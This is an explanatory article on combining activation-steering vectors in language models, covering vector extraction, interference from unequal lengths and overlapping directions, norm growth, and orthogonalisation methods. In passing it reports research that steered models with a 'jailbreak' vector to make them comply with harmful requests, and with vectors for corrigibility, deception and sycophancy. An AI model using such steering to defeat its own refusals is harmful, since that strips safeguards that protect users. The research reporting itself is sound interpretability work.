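# Combining Steering Vectors Without Training: Orthogonal Directions, Fixed Norms and Attention-Output Injection

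## Steering a language model by changing its activations

Activation steering controls what a large language model writes by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The weights, which are the parameters learned in training, stay the same. For example, a developer who wants more concise answers finds a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with concision and pushes the activations along it at every word. A larger push makes the answers more concise, and a push in the opposite direction makes them less concise. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, prompting offers no such way to adjust the strength of an attribute, and fine-tuning (further training on examples) requires updating the weights.

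Most published methods steer one attribute at a time, but real uses often call for several. A reply to an upset customer, for example, may need to be concise, cautious and empathetic. Adding the steering vectors together tends to garble the text or let one attribute dominate. Proposed remedies are to set the vectors' directions at right angles to one another, keep the length of the model's activation vectors fixed, or change only the output of its attention layers.

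### One token's path through a layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019), and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector that represents a token at any point in the stack is its activation there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the way that most steering research relies on. Each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, rather than replacing the activation it receives. The residual stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

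Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. A typical model processes a single token as follows.

1. A normalisation step takes a copy of the residual stream and rescales it to a standard size. The stream itself keeps its length.
2. The attention block combines this copy with those of the earlier tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, each carrying information from other positions in the text to this one.
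3. A matrix at the end of the block, the output projection, turns the heads' results into one vector with as many entries as the stream. This vector is the attention output, and the layer adds it to the stream.
4. A second normalisation step rescales a copy of the updated stream.
5. The MLP block processes that copy, for this token alone, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

With normalisation left out, as Akar (2026) does in a thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, the layer comes down to two lines:

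s = h + attention(h and the earlier tokens)

h_next = s + MLP(s)

The MLP block takes s, the stream after attention has written to it, as input rather than h. For example, if the stream before attention is (2, 1) and the attention output is (1, −2), the MLP block receives their sum, (3, −1). Replacing the attention output with (2, 1), a vector of the same length, changes that input to (4, 2). Changing the attention output therefore changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer, even though the block itself is unmodified.

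After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

### Extracting a steering vector and adding it

Steering rests on an assumption that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis: concepts such as politeness or refusal correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. If that holds, subtraction can find the direction. One collects texts that show the attribute and texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and takes the difference of the two averages:

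v = (mean activation with the attribute) − (mean activation without it)

Steering then replaces each activation h by

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. Take a model with only two dimensions. Two concise answers give the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), with average (5, 6). Two long-winded answers give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with average (2, 2). The steering vector for concision is (3, 4). A token whose activation is (4, −3) moves to (5.5, −1) at strength 0.5, and to (2.5, −5) at strength −0.5. Because later layers build on the same running total, the change carries forward through the rest of the model.

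Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave the method its present form in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They introduced activation addition, a name that now covers any steering of the form h + αv. Their version needed only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran each prompt through the model, subtracted one set of activations from the other at one layer, scaled the difference and added it to the activations of the user's prompt. Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions that used wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

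A single pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate of a steering vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that showed the behaviour and the other with the alternative letter, so little else could differ. They recorded activations at that letter and added the averaged difference at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, a model from Meta, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (accepting changes to oneself) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at strength −1. Sycophancy hardly changed, going from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with it. Larger strengths made free-form answers worse, so the team used a limited range.

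The results are uneven partly because the subtraction always yields a vector, even when the attribute has no clean direction of its own. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two sets of activations, which gives 25 / (2 + 2) = 6.25 in the toy example. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's choices. The tests were all multiple-choice, so the result may not apply to the quality of longer text.

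As of late 2026, steering for one attribute works, but it does not outperform a good prompt. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, 19 of them forms of activation steering, on two small Gemma 2 models from Google. None of the 19 made the model express the target concept more strongly than a tailored prompt did without also doing more damage elsewhere. The plain difference of means did rather badly. On the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.26 points, while the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01.

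Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by filtering out of the vector the variation that other concepts share. On Gemma-2-9B, their vectors did better than a short instruction at inducing emotions (89 against 77 out of 100) and personality traits (82 against 70), but worse on AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended concepts (0.84 against 1.03 out of 2). Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts, since Yang and colleagues had a language model write one for each concept, while Xenos and colleagues used a brief stock instruction.

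### Length, angle and overlap

The norm of a vector is its length, calculated with Pythagoras' theorem. The concision vector (3, 4) has norm √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing a vector by its norm gives a unit vector, which has the same direction and length 1. For the concision vector, this is (0.6, 0.8).

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) divided by the product of their norms. It ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, and is 0 when the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. The table compares (3, 4) with three other vectors of length 5.

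| Other vector | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 | nearly the same direction |
| (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 | orthogonal |
| (−3, −4) | −9 − 16 = −25 | −1 | opposite |

The overlap of a vector with a direction is its dot product with the unit vector in that direction. The overlap of (4, 3) with the concision direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. This is almost the vector's full length of 5, so if (4, 3) were the vector for a second attribute, steering with it would also make the text more concise.

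The token's activation in the earlier example started at (4, −3), orthogonal to the concision vector. Steering moved it to (5.5, −1), which raised its cosine similarity with that vector to 0.45 and its norm from 5 to about 5.6. Activation addition generally changes both length and direction, whereas a rotation changes only direction.

Real steering vectors partly align with or oppose one another. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. At layer 14, the "concise" and "expert" vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.45, and "casual" and "empathetic" had 0.46. These values are large in magnitude for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two directions picked at random are almost always close to orthogonal.

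Some of the overlap can come from the example texts and have little to do with the attribute. Xenos and colleagues deliberately drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. When they built a steering vector from these examples by subtracting averages, without their filter, it had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score dropped by 46%.

The right steering strength depends on the norm of the activations, which can vary widely between layers. In *GEMS*, a proposal for adding several directions at once, Deng (2026) found that the norm of the residual stream in the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B-Base grew from 2.1 at the first layer to 84.7 at the last. A steering vector of length 5 would be more than twice as long as the residual stream at the first layer, but only about 6% of its length at the last. Xenos and colleagues avoid this problem by setting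 the strength as a proportion of each token's norm.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

"Superposition" has two uses in this literature, sometimes in the same paper. The older one comes from the superposition hypothesis, a conjecture about how trained networks store what they have learned. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but for vastly more nearly orthogonal ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can use these nearly orthogonal directions to store extra features. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

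The drawback is that features interfere with each other. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calculates this interference for the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.31. If two neighbours are active at strength 1, the dot product of their sum with the first direction is 1.31 instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable as long as few features are active together.

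In Deng's sense, weighted superposition is something a person does to a model by multiplying several chosen directions by weights and adding them into one activation. For example, the unit vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are orthogonal, and adding them with weights 2 and 1 gives (2, 1). This sum has an overlap of 2 with the first direction and 1 with the second, so both weights can be recovered exactly, unlike in the pentagon. Interference follows the same arithmetic in both senses of superposition, but Deng's sense lacks the protection of sparsity, because adding three steering vectors at every token keeps all three active all the time.

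### Why people want training-free methods

A steering method is training-free if it needs no gradient-based fitting, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters by which networks learn. The method computes the directions from recorded activations using some algebra. This saves computing time, though not always much. Panickssery and colleagues produced a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a model with seven billion parameters took ten minutes on two.

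The stronger reason to avoid training is flexibility. Several methods learn how to combine a particular set of attributes, and as Ghasemi and colleagues note, replacing or adding even one attribute then requires new labelled data and another round of training. Their benchmark has 13 personality traits, which make 78 possible pairs and 286 triples. With a training-free method, 13 stored vectors cover all of these combinations, and a user can switch an attribute on or off between replies.

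Steering still requires some search over layers and strengths. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer to find the best one. When Ghasemi and colleagues ran contrastive activation addition as a baseline, they tuned the strength separately for each combination of attributes, using the largest value that left the text coherent.

### How researchers measure the results

A test of steering has to establish whether each attribute became stronger and whether the model still works. Researchers usually use another language model as a judge of attribute strength; Ghasemi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate each attribute from 0 to 10. Measures of whether the model still works are of little use without such ratings, because an unsteered model passes them all.

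Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. The calculation averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then exponentiates the result. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/15 would have a perplexity of 15, which is about what Deng recorded for the unsteered Qwen model on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Deng's test measures how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote. Turner and colleagues also had a separate model score the steered model's own output to gauge its fluency, which gives a perplexity that is not comparable with the first kind.

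A coherence score is a judge model's rating, usually from 0 to 100, of whether an output is grammatical, consistent and responsive to the prompt. Even without steering, the models that Ghasemi and colleagues tested scored only about 90 to 94.

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems, and the score is the percentage that the model solves. Each answer is a single number, so a program can mark it without a judge.

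## Why adding several steering vectors at once goes wrong

Activation addition extends to several attributes in an obvious way. Each attribute gets its own steering vector and strength, and everything goes into one sum:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* and called merging the vectors "largely unsuccessful". They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. Each question had two answers, one of which matched the behaviour, and the score was the share of matching answers.

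They first tuned each vector on its own. Four of the five could both raise and lower the score for their behaviour, but the sycophancy vector barely changed its score. They then merged all five into a single vector at layer 15. They tried eight versions, taking the sum or the mean, using the tuned strengths or setting every strength to 1, and adding or subtracting the result. Only the myopia score still moved substantially in the intended direction. The effect on wealth seeking mostly disappeared, and adding the merged vector generally lowered the anti-immigration score, which it should have raised. Some of the merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

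Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking moved about as far as they had under individual steering, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration moved less and more erratically. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's next-token accuracy on ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points. Van der Weij and colleagues suggested that the vectors interfered with one another less when they were in separate layers. But Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that neither this study nor the few that followed it traced success or failure to a specific cause.

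Later measurements suggest three possible causes: the vectors differ in length, their directions overlap or oppose one another, and adding them all makes the activation too long.

### Unequal lengths

When steering vectors are added together, longer vectors have more influence on the sum. Ghasemi and colleagues compared the longest and shortest personality-trait vectors at three depths in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 7, the longest was 2.8 times the length of the shortest. The ratio was smaller deeper in the model, at 1.4 in layer 14 and 1.6 in layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed from layer to layer.

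If one steering vector is 2.8 times as long as another, that is enough to overwhelm the shorter vector's attribute when the two are added. For example, the orthogonal vectors (2.8, 0) and (0, 1) sum to (2.8, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the first and only 0.34 with the second. At a ratio of 1.4, the similarities are 0.81 and 0.58, so the sum still favors the longer vector but represents both attributes substantially.

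Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in four larger models from the Llama and Qwen families. They extracted vectors for reply language, concision and "jailbreak" (compliance with harmful requests). The three vectors had similar lengths in the early layers. Towards the end of each model, the language and jailbreak vectors grew much longer, while the concision vector stayed comparatively short.

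Dividing every vector by its norm, as Kang and colleagues did before steering, removes this imbalance. It does not make the attributes equally responsive, so the best strength for each still has to be found. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best strengths for their unit vectors, each at its own layer, were 40 for language, 60 for concision and 80 for jailbreak.

### Overlapping and opposing directions

Vectors of equal length can still interfere if they aren't orthogonal. The table shows the result of adding two unit vectors, each at strength 1. The last column gives the sum's overlap with either direction, which is how strongly each attribute is actually steered. Without interference, it would be 1.

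| Cosine similarity | Example | Length of the sum | Push along each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | "concise" and "expert" | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 0 | orthogonal vectors | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.46 | "casual" and "empathetic" | 1.71 | 1.46 |
| 0.80 | two nearly redundant attributes | 1.90 | 1.80 |

The first and third rows use the cosines that Ghasemi and colleagues measured for conversational tones. "Concise" and "expert" cancel almost half of each other's push, while "casual" and "empathetic" each get nearly 50% more push than intended. Raising both strengths from 1 to 1.82 would give "concise" and "expert" their full push. But nobody knows in advance how much push each attribute needs, and changing one vector's strength alters the push along every direction that is not orthogonal to that vector. With many attributes, tuning therefore becomes a search over all the strengths together.

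Choosing another layer changes the pattern of interference but does not avoid it. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the same pair of tones could be almost orthogonal at one depth and strongly opposed at another. Some of the overlap also reflects what the words mean, and no choice of geometry will make a reply both honest and dishonest. Among the 13 personality traits they studied, most pairs had small cosines when averaged over the model, but deception and dishonesty reached 0.76, and honesty and dishonesty about −0.52.

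Plain addition deteriorated quickly in their tests. They counted the share of targeted attributes that scored higher than in the unsteered model:

| Model and attributes | One at a time | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, tones | 95% | 49% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, personality traits | 93% | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tones | 97% | 56% | 40% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, personality traits | 100% | 29% | 28% |
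| Llama-3.1-8B, tones | 93% | 47% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, personality traits | 97% | 58% | 58% |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 32% instead of 42% for pairs of traits on Llama-3.2-3B, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single number. Ghasemi and colleagues limited the steering strength for each combination to keep the text coherent, so the failures appeared as attributes that did not change rather than as garbled text. The counts do not show how much of the loss came from the vectors' unequal lengths and how much from the angles between them.

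Kang and colleagues looked for a link between the angle separating two vectors and how well they combine. Their language, jailbreak and concision vectors were all close to orthogonal at every depth, though language and concision had slightly positive cosines in the late layers. Language and jailbreak also combined better than language and concision, relative to prompts that asked for the same things. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the jailbreak vector weakened steering only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in the late layers.

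This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Models often refuse prompts that ask for harmful content, so prompting is an easier baseline to beat for the jailbreak pair than for the concision pair. The overlap also appeared in late layers, but the vectors were added earlier, at layers 6 and 14 of 32 in the smaller Llama model. The overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens to express the same text, so it may partly reflect length rather than a shared behaviour. Kang and colleagues call the support preliminary and the relationship imperfect.

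### Growth in norm

Even a single vector can do damage if the push is too large. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the push may move activations outside the range the model normally produces, or may disturb other features entangled with the intended one. Both risks grow with steering strength, and adding several vectors can raise the total strength without anyone noticing.

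Deng tested the effect of combining steering vectors in Qwen3.5-4B-Base, using three labelled empathy, accountability and minimalism. Each vector was the model's average activation on a short statement of principle minus its average activation on a neutral prompt, a chief executive's memo about closing a project. Deng added all three to the attention output at each layer from 9 to 20 (counting from 0) and measured perplexity on 100 passages from Wikitext-2.

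| Steering strength | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 14.97 |
| 0.05 | 22.01 |
| 0.10 | 99.79 |
| 0.20 | 9,091 |
| 0.30 | 80,186 |
| 0.50 | 127,598 |
| 1.00 | 644,766 |

The usable range of strengths is very narrow. A strength of 0.05 already raises perplexity by 47%, and at 0.3 the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 80,000. But the sweep has no run with a single vector, so it does not show that three vectors are worse than one with an equally large total push.

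Deng fixed the strength at 0.5, ran the memo prompt, and recorded the norm of the residual stream after every layer.

| Layer | Normal norm | Norm with three vectors added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 1.09 |
| 13 | 10.5 | 20.8 | 1.98 |
| 18 | 13.4 | 45.5 | 3.40 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 67.9 | 3.39 |
| 24 | 35.3 | 73.2 | 2.07 |
| 30 | 61.3 | 97.4 | 1.59 |
| 31 | 84.7 | 91.9 | 1.09 |

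The first addition lengthens the stream by only 9%, but later additions accumulate, and by layer 18 the stream is 3.4 times its normal length. The additions alone may not explain this growth. Deng's extraction step scales each vector to length 1. If the test used those unit vectors, three of them at strength 0.5 could add at most 1.5 per layer, or 18 over twelve layers. At layer 20 the stream was 48 longer than normal, so in that case most of the excess would have come from the model's own blocks as they processed activations unlike those in training.

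Each of those blocks works on a rescaled copy of the stream, so the stream's length affects them only indirectly, through the mixture of normal and steering content in that copy. At layer 20, the normal stream has length 20 and the steered one about 68. Even if the steered stream kept all the normal content, rescaling would shrink that content to less than a third of its usual size.

Adding the three vectors badly degraded the model's output. Before steering, the model's first choice for the next word was "we", with a probability of 43%. With the vectors added, its first choice was "self", at 11%, and the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) rose from 3.37 to 7.37. When Deng let the model write with the same three vectors and no safeguards, it kept repeating phrases such as "the exquisite, self-moralizing certainties of self-vulnerability" with small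 variations.

### Overlap does not explain the lost alignment

Deng argues that norm is only part of the problem, and that the vectors also weaken one another because they overlap. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. In Deng's account, the part the vectors share accumulates while the part unique to each one fades, so alignment with all three should fall. To test this, Deng measured the cosine similarity between the final layer's activation and each of the three directions. It dropped from 0.64–0.66 with one vector at a time to 0.38–0.43 with all three together.

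A small example shows why this does not follow. Take three vectors that share one large component and have one smaller component each:

v₁ = (4, 2, 0, 0)

v₂ = (4, 0, 2, 0)

v₃ = (4, 0, 0, 2)

Each of the three vectors has length √20 ≈ 4.47, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 16/20 = 0.8, close to the average for Deng's vectors. Their sum is (12, 2, 2, 2). Its length is 12.49, or 2.79 times that of one vector, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with each of them. Because the vectors point in similar directions, adding them produces a long vector that points in a similar direction too.

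Overlap alone should therefore raise alignment. Suppose the stream starts orthogonal to the vectors, and adding one of them gives a cosine of 0.65, as in Deng's single-vector runs. This requires an added vector slightly shorter than the stream itself. Adding all three at the same strength should then give a cosine of about 0.86 with each direction. Even if the three vectors split one vector's strength between them, the cosine would be 0.58. The measured values are well below both.

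A more likely cause is the size of the combined push. Steering simply adds the vectors to the stream, but the final activation also contains what later layers added in response, and those layers were working far outside their normal range. The norms suggest this: in the last layer, the unsteered stream's norm grew from 61 to 85, while the steered stream's shrank from 97 to 92. For it to shrink, the last layer's output must have pointed partly against what was already there. One could test this directly by shortening the combined push to the length of a single vector and measuring the alignment again, but Deng reports no such run.

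Overlap also weakens each vector's unique component relative to the component they share. In the example, the component unique to v₁ makes up 20% of v₁'s squared length but less than 3% of the sum's. Shortening the sum to the length of one vector, to keep the model stable, cuts each unique component from 2 to 0.72. Nearly all the steering is then along the shared component, so the attributes blur together. The cosine with v₁ barely reflects this and stays high, because most of v₁ is the shared component.

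The shared component may have little to do with the attributes. Deng subtracted the same memo from three abstract statements written in a similar style, so each difference probably also contains whatever separates an abstract statement from a memo. Ghasemi and colleagues instead gave the model the same questions with opposite instructions for each tone, such as "brief" and "verbose", and the cosines between their tone vectors were much lower. So some of the interference in Deng's experiment may come from how the vectors were made.

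### Whether length and direction are separate causes

Deng concludes that excess length and overlap act independently, so that fixing one leaves the other in place, but the arithmetic links them more closely. Three orthogonal unit vectors sum to a length of 1.73, while three with pairwise cosines of 0.8 sum to 2.79. Overlap thus makes the combined push 61% longer, and removing the overlap would also shorten the push. Adding length can also change direction, since a push at right angles to the residual stream that makes the stream 3.4 times as long also turns it by 73°. Deng leaves open whether norm and direction are independent in the residual stream or only look separable because of how the intervention works.

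Establishing independence would take four runs: plain addition, orthogonal vectors without a fixed length, a fixed length without orthogonal vectors, and both remedies together. Deng reports all but the run with orthogonal vectors alone. Fixing the length alone prevented the collapse, although one direction tended to dominate the text. This is good evidence that the collapse depends on length, but it does not show how much orthogonal vectors would have helped on their own.

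A study of writing style comes close to supplying the missing run. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, took stylistic preferences from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to suit particular users. The preferences include rhetorical questions, emojis and an archaic style. For each one they chose the layer (16 or 20) and the strength that gave the strongest expression while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or more. They then combined two vectors in several ways:

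- An orthogonalised sum removes from the second vector its overlap with the first, then adds both at their tuned strengths.
- Separate layers keep each vector at its own layer and strength.
- A tuned mean averages the two vectors after scaling each by its tuned strength.
- A unit mean averages the two unit vectors and multiplies the result by one fixed strength.

The table gives the change in average expression compared with steering for one preference at a time, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the coherence score.

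| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: expression | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: expression | Llama-3.1-8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit mean, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit mean, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Limiting the size of the push kept the text coherent, but making the vectors orthogonal did not. This fits the view that garbled text comes mainly from pushing too hard. The tuning procedure helps explain why, since each vector's strength was already close to the largest that kept the text coherent when used alone. Adding two such vectors was therefore too much, whatever the angle between them. The comparison is imperfect because the orthogonalised sum and the tuned mean apply only when both vectors have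 the same best layer. For other pairs, Subbiah and colleagues used separate layers instead, so the first three rows partly share the same runs.

The poor coherence with separate layers also contrasts with the 2024 finding by Van der Weij and colleagues that separate layers help. Their finding may not carry over to longer text, because they needed only a one-word or one-letter answer from the model. Such an answer can still be usable when the model is too disrupted to write a coherent paragraph.

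Averaging steering vectors weakens the effect of each one. The mean of two orthogonal unit vectors pushes half as far along each direction as one vector would, and the mean of four pushes a quarter as far. The total length also falls, from 0.71 with two vectors to 0.5 with four. When Subbiah and colleagues went from two preferences to four without changing the strength, coherence rose and expression fell, as expected. They suggest that the strength needs to rise with the number of vectors, which means retuning it for each number. The same trade-off applies to BILLY, a method for blending personas that, according to *SYNC* (2026), averages its vectors to avoid the large displacements that a sum would cause.

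With four preferences, most methods scored zero or below for expression, on a scale from −2 to 2. Part of this decline came from the tasks rather than from combining vectors. The tests with more preferences used PLUME's summaries and emails, where many of the vectors had much less effect even when used alone. Giving the vectors equal lengths did not guarantee that the preferences were expressed equally. With the unit mean at layer 20 of the Qwen model, one preference in each pair averaged 63.0 and the other 49.7.

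Ghasemi and colleagues tested which problems remain when steering leaves the activation's norm unchanged. On Llama-3.2-3B, they combined two norm-preserving rotations, one towards empathy and one towards sycophancy, in six simple ways that either merged their effects or applied one after the other. Coherence stayed between 90 and 93, compared with 92.8 without steering. Empathy went from 6.75 out of 10 to between 6.75 and 7.56, but sycophancy barely moved from 1.94, staying between 1.88 and 2.00.

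They attribute the failure to interference between the separate rotations. However, their comparison doesn't include a run that rotates towards sycophancy alone, and sycophancy didn't change, regardless of which rotation came last. Sycophancy may have been hard to change by rotation, even on its own.

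## Ways of making steering directions orthogonal

If steering vectors interfere because they overlap, removing the overlap before adding them should reduce the interference. The standard procedure is Gram-Schmidt, which subtracts from each vector its projection onto the span of the earlier vectors. Some other methods keep the original vectors but change how they measure an activation, while others learn separate directions through training.

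### Gram-Schmidt step by step

Gram-Schmidt turns a list of vectors v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on into orthogonal unit vectors e₁, e₂, e₃:

1. Divide v₁ by its length to get e₁.
2. Subtract from v₂ its overlap with e₁, which leaves v₂ − (v₂ · e₁)e₁. Divide this remainder by its length to get e₂.
3. Subtract from v₃ its overlaps with e₁ and e₂, and divide the remainder by its length to get e₃.
4. Treat every further vector in the same way, subtracting its overlaps with all the directions found so far.

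In an example with three unit vectors, v₁, v₂ and v₃, each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the other two. The first direction, e₁, is v₁. v₂ has an overlap of 0.8 with e₁, and subtracting its component along e₁ leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.60, which is scaled to unit length to give e₂. v₃ has an overlap of 0.8 with e₁ and of (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.27 with e₂, so its remainder has length √(1 − 0.8² − 0.27²) = 0.54.

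The final division multiplies these remainders by 1.67 and 1.86 to bring them back to length 1, which also enlarges any errors in them. A steering vector contains some random error because it is an average over a limited number of examples, and the subtraction leaves most of that error in place. Rescaling enlarges the error more as the overlap grows. At a cosine of 0.95, only 0.31 of the second vector's length remains, so rescaling more than triples the error. If a vector is an exact linear combination of the earlier ones, nothing remains to rescale and the procedure fails.

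### Why the order matters

The three vectors from the earlier example, (4, 2, 0, 0), (4, 0, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 2), also have pairwise cosines of 0.8. Suppose they represent caution, empathy and politeness, and their large first entry represents a gentle tone they share. The table shows what remains of each vector after Gram-Schmidt processes them in that order, before rescaling.

| Attribute | Original vector | Remainder | Share of length kept |
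|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| Empathy | (4, 0, 2, 0) | (0.8, −1.6, 2, 0) | 0.60 |
| Politeness | (4, 0, 0, 2) | (0.44, −0.89, −0.89, 2) | 0.54 |

Because caution comes first, its vector keeps the gentle tone. That tone makes up 80% of the squared length of the caution vector, but only 9% of the empathy remainder and 3% of the politeness remainder. The empathy remainder also has a negative entry where caution has its own component, so steering along it makes the text less cautious in that respect. This remainder represents what distinguishes empathy from caution, rather than empathy itself. Likewise, the politeness remainder represents what distinguishes politeness from the other two. If the order were reversed, the politeness vector would keep the gentle tone and the caution vector would be left with 0.54 of its length.

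Removing the shared component from the later vectors can help or hurt, depending on where that component comes from. If it comes from the way someone wrote the example texts, removing it improves the later vectors, though the first vector keeps all of it. If it is a real part of each attribute, the later vectors lose much of their intended effect. Deception and dishonesty, which had a cosine of 0.76 in the tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, probably do overlap in meaning. Whichever came second would keep 65% of its length and would represent the difference between two near-synonyms.

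Adding the new directions with equal weights steers the original attributes unequally. The sum e₁ + e₂ + e₃ has an overlap of 1 with each new direction, but its overlaps with the original unit vectors are 1.00 for caution, 1.40 for empathy and 1.60 for politeness. The caution direction also overlaps with the original empathy and politeness vectors, so attributes later in the order are steered more strongly. Deng, whose GEMS method uses Gram-Schmidt, treats both the order and the weights as settings to adjust.

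An alternative that does not depend on order comes from the quantum chemist Per-Olov Löwdin. *Symmetric orthogonalization*, as it is known, adjusts all the vectors at once, and *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025), a paper on quantum theory, recommends it for that reason. With the unit vectors as the columns of a matrix S, the new directions are the columns of

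E = S(SᵀS)^(−1/2)

The matrix SᵀS contains every pairwise dot product, so the formula treats all the vectors alike. For three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8, each new direction has a cosine of 0.84 with its own original vector and 0.39 with the other two. With Gram-Schmidt, the three new directions have cosines of 1.00, 0.60 and 0.54 with their own original vectors. *LOCU* (2026) applies Löwdin's formula to competing updates during training, but the formula would work equally well on steering vectors.

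### Changing the coordinates instead of the vectors

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) keeps the original steering vectors and changes the coordinates used to describe the activation. For example, the steering vectors u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. The activation (2, 0.6) equals 1.2u₁ + u₂, so its coordinates in terms of the steering vectors are (1.2, 1). In the same coordinates, u₁ is (1, 0) and u₂ is (0, 1), which are orthogonal by construction.

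The activation has an overlap of 2 with u₁ but a u₁ coordinate of only 1.2, because the other 0.8 of the overlap comes from u₂. The coordinate therefore measures the attribute after removing the other steering vectors' contributions to the overlap.

A real activation has thousands of entries, and most of it lies outside the space that a few steering vectors span. The efficient version of the method therefore works only within that space:

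1. Before generation, find orthogonal unit vectors Q that span the same space as the steering vectors U, and write the steering vectors in terms of them: V = QᵀU.
2. For each activation x, calculate q = Qᵀx, the part inside that space, and set aside the rest, r = x − Qq.
3. Solve Vz = q. The solution z has one coordinate for each attribute.
4. Change the coordinates from z to the desired values z_s.
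5. Rebuild the activation as r + QVz_s.

For three attributes and Llama 2 7B activations, which have 4,096 entries, this takes tens of thousands of multiplications per activation, compared with about 17 million for multiplying by a full change-of-coordinates matrix. The first step can use Gram-Schmidt to compute Q. The order in which it processes the vectors does not matter here, because the coordinates still refer to the original vectors.

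### Setting a position rather than pushing

Activation addition pushes every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Ogasawara and colleagues propose setting its position along the steering vector instead:

x′ = x + (t − x · u)u

Here u is the unit steering vector and t is the target overlap. A strength of 1 sets the activation's overlap with u to the average for texts that show the attribute, and a strength of −1 sets it to the average for texts that lack it. An activation already at the target does not move, so applying the same setting twice has no further effect.

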